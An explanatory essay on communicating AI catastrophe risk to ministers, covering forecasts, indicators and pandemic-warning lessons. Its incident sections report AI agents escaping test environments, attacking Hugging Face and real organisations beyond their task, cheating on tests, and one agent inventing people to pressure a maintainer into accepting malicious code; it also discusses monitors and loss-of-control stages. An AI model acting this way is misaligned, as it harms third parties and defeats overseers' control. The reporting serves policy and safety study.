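AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly terrible outcome at 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put it at 10% or more. These answers are three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

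Quoting only the 5%, or only the share above 10%, would mislead the minister by omission. A scientist who quotes both tells the minister that a typical researcher gives the disaster a small chance and that a large minority gives it a considerably bigger one. Both 5% and 10% are above the 2% threshold in the earlier example, but that doesn't prove the testing law is worth passing, because researchers who build AI have no special knowledge of what a law would prevent.

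The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by about 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may have no protection when a danger appears suddenly. The report does not recommend which mistake to risk. The cost-loss rule can help governments choose, because it puts a price on each mistake. In the earlier example, acting needlessly wastes $2 billion, and failing to act before a disaster gives up $100 billion of protection.

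### When forecasters change their minds

A minister who has just absorbed one forecast may soon hear that it has been replaced. The *AI 2027* forecasters revised theirs several times in 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure later corrected to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident.

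Less than three months later, the forecasts changed sharply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They now expect AI to surpass the best human researchers at AI research in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

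Croxton (2026) reported the news to defence readers in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a headline that made the admission of error the main point. People who follow AI closely disagreed about how far to go. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the change was overdue but in the right direction, and worried that some people now expected superintelligence in 2027. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

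In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed position. Anthropic's faster progress might come as much from extra computing power for experiments as from AI's help. Some outside calculations also relied on informal polls of the company's staff about how much AI sped up their own work. Tadepalli calculated that if AI really made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. A survey at OpenAI implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research also doesn't show that AI will soon surpass people at everything else.

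The August forecast deserves some criticism, since the forecasters grew more confident shortly before an event they had considered very unlikely. That is a reason to use wider ranges in both directions, but a minister could take all this as proof that forecasters don't know what they are talking about. It isn't evidence that forecasters generally exaggerate. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts and forecasters with excellent records had expected too little, while the heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much.

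The forecasters made their revision easier to accept by publishing updates regularly, grading their old predictions and looking for the fault in their model. A scientist can do the same on a small scale by telling the minister at the first meeting that the estimate will change and when to expect the next one.

The scientist should also say whether a revision affects the decision. If the testing law is worth passing at any probability above 2%, raising the estimate from 10% to 20% strengthens the case for the law but doesn't change the advice. Lowering it from 10% to 1% would reverse the advice. Mowshowitz makes the related point that plans should work whether or not superintelligence comes in 2027.

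The minister may also mistake the chance that very capable AI will arrive for the chance of disaster. The 35–65% refers only to arrival, and disaster requires something further to go wrong. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that such AI will arrive and a 10% chance of disaster if it does, the chance of disaster by this route is 5%. A scientist who quotes only the chance of arrival will alarm her more than the evidence justifies.

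### False alarms and lost trust

A minister who follows the cost-loss rule will often take precautions against disasters that would never have happened, and newspapers may call her decisions mistakes even when they were correct.

Tornadoes provide the best evidence on whether false alarms lead to more deaths. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, when about three-quarters of tornado warnings were false alarms. After allowing for other differences, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in an area's false alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. This was probably because people had stopped taking shelter, although Simmons and Sutter observed deaths, not what people were thinking.

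Other evidence is more reassuring. After two hurricanes in 1996, the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents of North and South Carolina and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on decisions to evacuate. Residents may forgive a hurricane warning more easily because they can watch the storm approach and see why officials were worried, even if it then turns away. Policymakers can't watch an AI disaster approach like this, so scientists have to show them the reasons for a warning in some other way.

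Stating the odds also seems to help. In an experiment by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants used a forecast and advice from a computer to decide each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads. They followed the advice less when it had produced many false alarms. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved both participants' trust in the advice and their decisions.

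Participants in that experiment got feedback every night, so they could learn that a 30% chance of frost usually meant no frost. A minister might receive one serious warning about AI in her career, so she can't check from experience whether the scientist's 5% estimate is reliable.

The scientist therefore has to explain in advance what five years without a disaster would mean. People who buy fire insurance don't feel cheated when their house doesn't burn down, because they knew it probably wouldn't. If the scientist tells the minister at the start that the disaster probably won't happen, its absence will be consistent with the warning. The same explanation sounds like an excuse if it comes afterwards. The scientist should also name a finding that would lower the estimate, such as several years of independent tests in which the most capable systems repeatedly failed to escape, so that the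 explanation doesn't make the warning impossible to refute.

### Rewriting the warning

The scientist's first draft might contain this sentence:

"AI could very likely escape human control within five years, with unpredictable and potentially catastrophic consequences, so the government must act before it is too late."

A minister who reads that advanced AI "could very likely" have "unpredictable" effects may take the probability to be anything from 20% to 95%. Words like "unpredictable" made people trust climate scientists less, and the warning doesn't mention what the government should do or how much it would cost. If nothing has happened after five years, the minister will remember the warning as wrong.

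A better version, with invented numbers, would be:

"I think there is about a 5% chance that an AI system will escape its makers' control within five years and do $1 trillion of damage. Other specialists' estimates run from under 1% to over 20%. A $2 billion testing programme that prevented a tenth of the damage would be worth paying for if the chance is above 2%."

The sentence is long, and the scientist might split it in two, but it gives the minister specific claims to dispute. If she thinks the chance is 1%, she should reject the programme, because that is below the threshold the scientist gave her. If her officials think that testing would avert only a hundredth of the damage, the programme is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20%, and the scientist has to defend the value of the tests rather than repeat the warning.

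The scientist could then add, "Such a disaster probably won't happen, with or without the programme. We would be paying for protection in case it does."

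## Using incidents and near-term indicators

A minister can check whether an AI system attacked a company last summer, or whether AI can finish longer tasks than it could a year ago, but she can't check a scientist's estimate that a disaster has a 5% chance. Incidents and trends like these can stand in for a harm that nobody has seen yet, as long as the same cause would produce both.

### When an incident replaced the executives

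In July and August 2026, the American research firm Engagious tested messages about AI on separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests. The first script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

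For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of an incident that July, in which OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable". Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible, and conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, though they still preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

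This is weak evidence about cause. The groups were small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. Engagious also changed other wording in the second script, adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction and dropping an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber. Removing the executives may have helped by itself, since many conservatives distrust them as messengers. The groups also included no policymakers.

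Participants in the first round had also supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The incident made the danger easier to believe, but they hadn't needed to believe in it to want AI systems tested. An incident would therefore probably help most with a minister who doubts the risk, and much less with one who doubts the proposed measures.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

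OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned down. It launched about 10,000 agents, copies of a model that work through a task by themselves. According to Senate testimony reported by Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, roughly 1,200 of them used a message board they were not supposed to have, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers.

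OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". It also describes an early sign that the company missed. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what the May discovery meant. Monitors that read the models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), but OpenAI was not running them on these tests. So even a company that employs many people to think about such behaviour can miss an early sign of it.

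Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The test instructions had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations the company had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

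The third disclosure came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI systems. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. Seventeen of these actions came from one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

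These events can be compared with a catastrophe by splitting a loss of control into four parts. An AI system has to take harmful actions that nobody asked for, it has to be able to get past the barriers around it, people have to fail to notice in time, and then they have to fail to stop it. The attack on Hugging Face showed the first three on a small scale, but not the fourth, because OpenAI could shut the agents down once it understood what they were doing. A scientist who tells the minister this will be harder to accuse of exaggeration.

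### A sign of danger or a faulty test

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the law professor Kate Klonick collected competing interpretations of it in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). Andrea Miotti of ControlAI saw a reason to ban superintelligence, while the security specialist Dan Guido saw "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick largely sides with Guido. She argues that OpenAI lowered its own safeguards, built a leaky test, and then described its carelessness in a way that advertised how powerful its models were.

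Others went further and called the incident a marketing stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replies that OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and ended up with the police involved, which is unlikely to attract customers.

The two serious readings lead to different predictions. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly in the software and procedures around the model. If the test was at fault, a model with good reason to think its target was real should have stopped. Anthropic then tested that prediction by replaying parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it kept attacking at about the same rate and stopped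 only when the evidence was unambiguous.

By September Anthropic (2026) had changed its mind and called the behaviour misaligned. It now thought its models had seen evidence that their surroundings were real and dismissed it because it got in the way of their task. It also regretted relying on what the models had written about their beliefs.

The faulty-test explanation still accounts for much of what happened, though the models made extensive use of the internet access they had. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed off from the internet as intended, and it found no sign of a model pursuing goals beyond its task. AISI asks readers to treat its case with "caution and nuance", because it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters against misuse.

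The scientist doesn't need to settle this dispute before writing to the minister. Whether the models are dangerous or the developers are careless, the scientist can truthfully write, "In July 2026 AI systems attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and their developer took more than a week to find out." The country needs somebody to test the models if they are dangerous, and somebody to check how the developers test them if the developers are careless. Klonick's remedies include compulsory incident reports and independent audits of containment, which a worried scientist would also want.

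The scientist should be careful with first accounts of an incident, though. Anthropic's account changed within six weeks. After METR studied the OpenAI case, Platformer ran a column titled *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Both revisions made the incidents look more serious, but the next revision might not.

### What makes an indicator useful

An incident shows that something can happen. A near-term indicator is something measurable now or soon that should change before the feared harm occurs, so it can show whether the harm is getting closer.

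A river gauge upstream of a town is a good model for a near-term indicator. Floodwater has to pass the gauge before it reaches the houses, so the reading rises first. Decades of readings show what is normal. A named agency takes the readings, and the town has decided in advance at what height to evacuate.

An indicator is useful as a warning only if there is reason to expect it to change before the predicted harm occurs. It also needs a baseline, so that people can tell a real change from ordinary variation, and a named measurer, so that each side doesn't bring its own figures. Governments have to set the threshold before they see the reading, because afterward everyone with a stake in the result will argue about where it should be.

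### The length of task AI can finish

The best-known indicator for AI comes from METR, which records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. This length should increase before a loss of control over AI research, because a system that takes over the research would have to complete long tasks unaided.

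The trend has been faster than forecasters expected. In January 2026, when the best model stood at about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the figure would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. But the 12-hour estimate had a wide uncertainty range, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for the new model.

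The growth rate of the task length AI can handle is more reliable than the length itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, an error of that size equals nearly five months of progress, so a law that took effect when AI could finish a 100-hour task might start that much too early or too late.

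A steady doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't mean steady gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are also "getting harder to measure". When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. So AI could keep finishing longer tasks for some time before it can decide which research is worth doing. The minister should treat the indicator as a sign of how fast AI is improving, not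 of when it will be able to make that decision.

### The speed of AI research

The acceleration of AI research is closer to the harm in the note, where the scientist warns that AI may take over that research. It is also one of the few indicators with a threshold set in advance. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at twice the fastest pace the company had sustained before AI contributed much to the work, provided that AI is a plausible cause.

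METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025 is almost exactly on that line, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The estimate is imprecise. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

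The argument that followed is a preview of what happens when a measurement nears a threshold. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same document, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated that one of the company's leading measures implied 1.97. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had.

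Without the threshold, though, people would have been arguing about whether AI research had sped up "a lot" rather than about the difference between 1.97 and 2. A government that uses such a threshold should also say in advance which estimate counts and who decides whether the threshold has been crossed when the range includes it, as it nearly always will.

The bigger weakness is that access depends on the company. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which may well be true, but a minister who sees only the assessment's conclusion has to take it on trust. A company could also decline to repeat the exercise next year. Giving an institute the legal power to see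 the figures would fix this, and it is a small request.

### Counting incidents

The number of known incidents currently depends mostly on how hard people look for them, which limits its use as an indicator, even though small failures of control should come before large ones. Anthropic found three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. That search missed a set of records, and a fourth incident turned up in August. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. If every developer searched as thoroughly next year, the count could rise even if their models behaved better.

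A fixed test repeated on each new model avoids the problem. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A scientist who shows the minister the incidents should show her this good news too, because an indicator mentioned only when it gets worse is just an anecdote. The drop may also make the newer models look better than they are, because they took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case.

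| Indicator | Baseline | Who measures it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI can finish | Several years of models | METR | No agreed one |
| Speed-up of AI research | Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | METR, with evidence the company controls | Twice the earlier pace, set by Anthropic |
| Reported incidents | None, since the count depends on the search | Whoever decides to look | None |
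| Harmful actions in a repeated test | About 80% for Mythos 5 | Anthropic | None |

None of the four would meet the standards used in flood engineering. The repeated test is the easiest to improve, because a public institute could run it on every new system and publish a threshold before seeing the results. Developers would then train their models to pass, so the institute would have to keep some versions of the test secret.

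### Whether officials act on them

The attack on Hugging Face quickly got lawmakers' attention. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, a House Democrat and a House Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build ways to shut their systems down. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reports that senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI in September. One of them, the Republican Josh Hawley, used the recent warnings about existential risk to support the inquiry, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). He had a specific incident to investigate, and the warnings were a reason to treat it as more than an ordinary security breach.

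The White House did much less. When asked about controls after the incident, President Trump said, "I don't want to restrict", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), in early August the administration showed companies its framework for overseeing the most powerful models, and the final version had no process for public incident reports. The Jerusalem Post reported that Democrats and some of Trump's supporters blamed the limited response on his ties to the technology industry.

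In Liu's account of the Senate hearing on 30 September, nobody denied that the incident was serious. The senators disagreed about what China would do. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, a Republican. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts its internet so severely would let AI agents run unchecked. The incident had made the danger harder to doubt but had barely changed the argument about how to respond.

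Officials moved fastest where they already had the power to act. AISI ended all its test runs within an hour of the alert and began tightening its rules on internet access. Klonick reports that in June, before any of these disclosures, the Trump administration used existing export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public.

There is much less evidence of officials acting on the trend lines. METR's president testified at the September hearing, and Liu's report of his testimony includes the story of the agents but not the chart that made METR well known. That is only one journalist's selection, but it fits the usual finding that a vivid event gets onto an agenda more easily than a rising number.

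### Whether a small disaster would bring good law

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue up the political agenda. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that such an event rarely changes policy by itself. A law becomes likely when people see a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood allows it, all at the same time. The opportunity usually doesn't last long.

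In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected policy, and found large differences. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade before the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, drawing on bills that members had already written. Hurricanes did far more damage but led mostly to talk about relief, partly because no organised group of experts was pressing for prevention.

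The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant looks more like what happened in the summer of 2026. The reactor core partly melted, but hardly any radiation escaped. Opponents of nuclear power took the accident as proof of the danger, while supporters pointed out that the containment had held. The accident changed operator training and emergency planning more than it changed the law. Both sides can likewise use an AI incident with no visible victims to support their position.

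Some people who worry about AI hope that a small disaster will bring good law before a large one arrives. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Klonick fears that such incidents will instead lead to hasty law. A legislature that thinks the problem is an unstoppable machine will require a kill switch, she argues, which would do little about a company that misconfigures its own tests. A bad rule is also hard to remove once everyone has paid to comply with it, and she gives the cookie notices on websites as an example. An older example is Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act, which Parliament passed in 1991 within ten weeks of a dog badly injuring a six-year-old girl. It banned certain types of dog, and critics have complained ever since that it targets breeds instead of dangerous animals and careless owners.

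Both outcomes depend a lot on which proposals are ready when an incident happens. The scientist cannot choose when that will be, but can have the testing law drafted, costed and checked by critics beforehand, so that a minister in a hurry adopts something sensible.

A near miss may also make people more relaxed. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin studied this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), using decisions such as whether to protect oneself against a hurricane. People took fewer precautions after hearing a past escape described as a disaster that didn't happen, and more after hearing it described as one that almost happened.

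AISI's worst case can be presented as reassurance or as a warning. "Human review caught the malicious code" suggests that the system works. "The attack failed because one person was suspicious" describes the same event, but is the better sentence for the note because it is closer to AISI's own judgment that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

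## Tying the warning to a decision, with lessons from pandemics

A policymaker can fully believe a warning and still not act on it. If nobody has told her which decision is hers, when she has to make it and what she would lose by waiting, her officials keep working on things that have deadlines.

Britain's pandemic preparations are probably the best-documented example. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, could compel ministers to testify and hand over papers, so it was able to trace warnings through government in unusual detail.

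### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local agencies and prisons spent three days rehearsing the response to a flu pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers of Exercise Cygnus concluded that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They drew 22 lessons, including that neither the health service nor social care could expand fast enough.

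According to *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the prime minister, Theresa May, noted at a ministerial committee in February 2017 that a flu pandemic was the greatest risk the country faced. The committee wanted officials to look at more radical ways of limiting the spread, such as encouraging people outside essential services to stay at home. But nobody at the meeting mentioned the conclusion that the country's plans were inadequate.

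A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took on the work, with a deadline of early 2018 and a plan that left out the radical measures. Within months a senior official reported that the health department had not committed enough resources. The ministerial committee above the board never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while civil servants prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, with a real pandemic under way, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. The finished work included a draft emergency bill and some planning for excess deaths.

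Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he had found the arrangements reassuring because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". His question was sensible, but the answer he got was misleading. A board named for a problem is evidence that someone once took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone is still working on it.

Many people who could have used the findings never saw them. Only eight of 42 local emergency planning forums took part in the exercise. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report only in 2020, after another body went to court. Care home companies and the nurses' professional body could not learn from it either.

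Hallett thinks the board would have missed its deadline even without the preparations for a no-deal exit, which are the popular explanation for the unfinished work. She also blames high staff turnover, unclear responsibilities and a habit of writing more plans instead of fixing the problems.

Cygnus concerned flu, however, and did not forecast Covid-19. Its players never practised stopping a virus from spreading. Completing all 22 lessons would have helped hospitals and care homes cope, but it would not have given Britain mass testing.

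### Crimson Contagion and *A World at Risk*

In August 2019 the US health department, HHS, ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In its scenario, a new flu from China was expected to make 110 million Americans ill, according to HuffPost. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that HHS had no way to direct other departments during a pandemic and would immediately need more than $10 billion for vaccines and other supplies. It also found that American factories could not make enough masks, needles or medicines.

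The report on this exercise is dated January 2020, when the virus was already spreading, and HHS officials later told Congress's auditors that they had not had time to act on it. Its handling instructions were to share it only with people who needed to know and to lock it away when unattended. Even so, people often cite the exercise as a warning that the Trump administration ignored. HuffPost, relaying the *New York Times*, wrote that the administration had taken little action on the exercise's lessons.

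GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counts 74 exercises on biological threats involving several American agencies between 2009 and 2019. A sample of reports from exercises and real outbreaks showed the same weaknesses in coordination, information and planning throughout the decade. The agencies did not routinely review the results together, so nobody was responsible for noticing that the same weaknesses kept recurring.

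In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, published a third warning, *A World at Risk*, addressed to the whole world. The report warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It called on every head of government to commit money and appoint a senior coordinator, and it listed signs of progress to look for by September 2020.

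The pandemic arrived within four months, so few governments had a fair chance to respond. When the board reported again in September 2020, it described a collective failure to take preparedness seriously. In its first report, the board had included actions and a date, which Cygnus's lessons mostly lacked, but it had asked every head of government to act, which left each free to wait for the others.

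### What British ministers heard in early 2020

SAGE, the group of scientists that advises the British government in emergencies, first met about the virus on 22 January 2020 (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). The chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, gave evidence that in early February scientists had warned the prime minister, Boris Johnson, that between 100,000 and 300,000 people could die (Denison, 2023, *'UK was woefully unprepared'*).

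The Inquiry's executive summary, which East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces, calls February a "lost month". Neither the cabinet nor COBR, the government's crisis committee, met during the mid-February school holiday, and Johnson did not chair COBR until 2 March. The Inquiry attributes this to his optimism, his scepticism after earlier outbreaks and his other priorities. He had also received assurances that the country's plans were robust. Officials had left the work unfinished after Cygnus, and ministers' belief that it was done caused a second kind of harm.

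Ministers knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus, but they didn't realise that this case was becoming more likely. A worst case describes how bad things could get, but not what a minister should do when the odds change.

A minister who did exactly what the scientists recommended in the first days of March would also have acted late, because SAGE was advising the government to hold back restrictions until nearer the peak. Whitty and the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, feared that people would not comply for long, but the Inquiry found no basis for this idea in behavioural science. The BBC reports that containment had failed by 12 March, but that the experts did not advise a change because they did not know how far the virus had spread.

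On 13 March SAGE concluded that there were several times as many cases as it had thought and that hospitals would be overwhelmed. The government advised people to avoid contact from 16 March, closed schools and pubs from 20 March and announced a lockdown on 23 March. By then cases were doubling every three to four days, so a week's delay would multiply them by three to five.

The Inquiry accepted a modelled estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Nobody can test that figure directly, and it depends on the assumption that people would have complied just as well a week earlier. The Inquiry also thought that milder restrictions, introduced sooner, might have made a lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

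Ignorance is a much weaker excuse for the failings that autumn. By September everyone in government accepted that the virus was a threat, and testing was far better. Yet the UK government did not impose a short lockdown in late September or early October, and a longer one followed on 5 November. Hallett, in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, calls the repetition of the spring's failings "inexcusable". The Welsh government's advisers called for more restrictions on 5 October, but it did not introduce a two-week lockdown until 23 October, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. Better evidence of danger could hardly have helped by then. The governments needed to have agreed in advance which restrictions they would impose at each level of infection.

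### How much experience explains

Some governments acted much sooner on similar information. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four known cases, its officials met medical companies and asked them to develop a test. Regulators approved the first one about a week later, as Reuters reported that March. Taiwan recorded seven deaths from Covid-19 in 2020 and South Korea about 900, compared with more than 70,000 in Britain.

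The usual explanation is that both places had recently been through a frightening outbreak. SARS, an earlier coronavirus, killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, and a related virus, MERS, killed 38 in South Korea in 2015. South Korea ran short of tests during the MERS outbreak, and afterwards it changed the law to let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency. Its officials could therefore act on an uncertain warning without first arguing about whether they were allowed to.

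Experience alone did not guarantee speed. SARS also killed 44 people in Canada, which set up a public health agency in response. Canada's auditor general found in 2021 that this agency had gone on rating the risk to the country as low until mid-March 2020. New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS or MERS, yet it locked down before recording a single death. (It also had more time, because the virus arrived there later, and an island can close its borders more easily.)

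Governments can also draw the wrong lesson from experience. Britain had one confirmed case of SARS, and swine flu in 2009 turned out to be mild. Hallett thinks swine flu made British governments feel safer than they were. These few countries differ in too many ways to settle how much experience matters, but past outbreaks seem to have helped most where they led to a legal power that officials could use straight away. A government that has never had a serious AI accident can still create such a power.

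### What studies of war and terrorism add

In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), Alexander George and Jane Holl examined why governments fail to respond to warnings of war. They argued that taking a warning seriously forces a leader to face hard choices, which gives her a reason to doubt it. They also pointed out that even an ambiguous warning can justify modest steps, such as gathering more information. On those grounds, Britain could have expanded its testing in early February without deciding anything about a lockdown.

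Meyer, De Franco and Otto divide warnings into claims about knowledge, relevance and action. SAGE supplied knowledge, but it does not make policy, and the Inquiry found that the government did not give it clear objectives. Intelligence analysts usually keep out of policy too, because recommending an action can make their assessments look biased. This division of labour is reasonable, but it works only if someone else has the job of turning the assessment into a choice for the minister.

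Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares failed warnings with successful ones, whereas most studies look only at failures. Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American commanders had plenty of general warnings that war was coming. Six months later, naval codebreakers predicted the place, day and direction of the attack on Midway, and Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted the prediction enough to send his aircraft carriers there. Dahl argues that prevention takes both a specific warning and a receptive leader, and that general warnings about a growing threat rarely achieve much.

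This is discouraging for anyone warning about AI, because nobody can say when or where a loss of control would happen. But the scientist can be specific about the minister's decision. "AI may escape control within five years" is vague in the same way as the warnings before Pearl Harbor. The scientist could instead say, "Your bill closes to amendments on 31 March, and without this clause your institute can't inspect a system that has attacked a hospital." The minister then knows where and by when she can act, even though the danger remains uncertain.

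### Whether the warnings were as clear as they look now

Anyone reading about Exercise Cygnus today is prone to hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. He gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Participants who had first read that a particular outcome happened rated it as more likely than other participants did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they had not known.

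Accounts of past warnings also leave out those that did not come true. In 2005 the United Nations coordinator for bird flu said that a pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people, but that pandemic did not come. In July 2009 British officials planned for up to 65,000 deaths from swine flu, but fewer than 500 people died. A prime minister who remembered both episodes in February 2020 would have had some reason to be sceptical, although a planning figure for a bad case is not a prediction.

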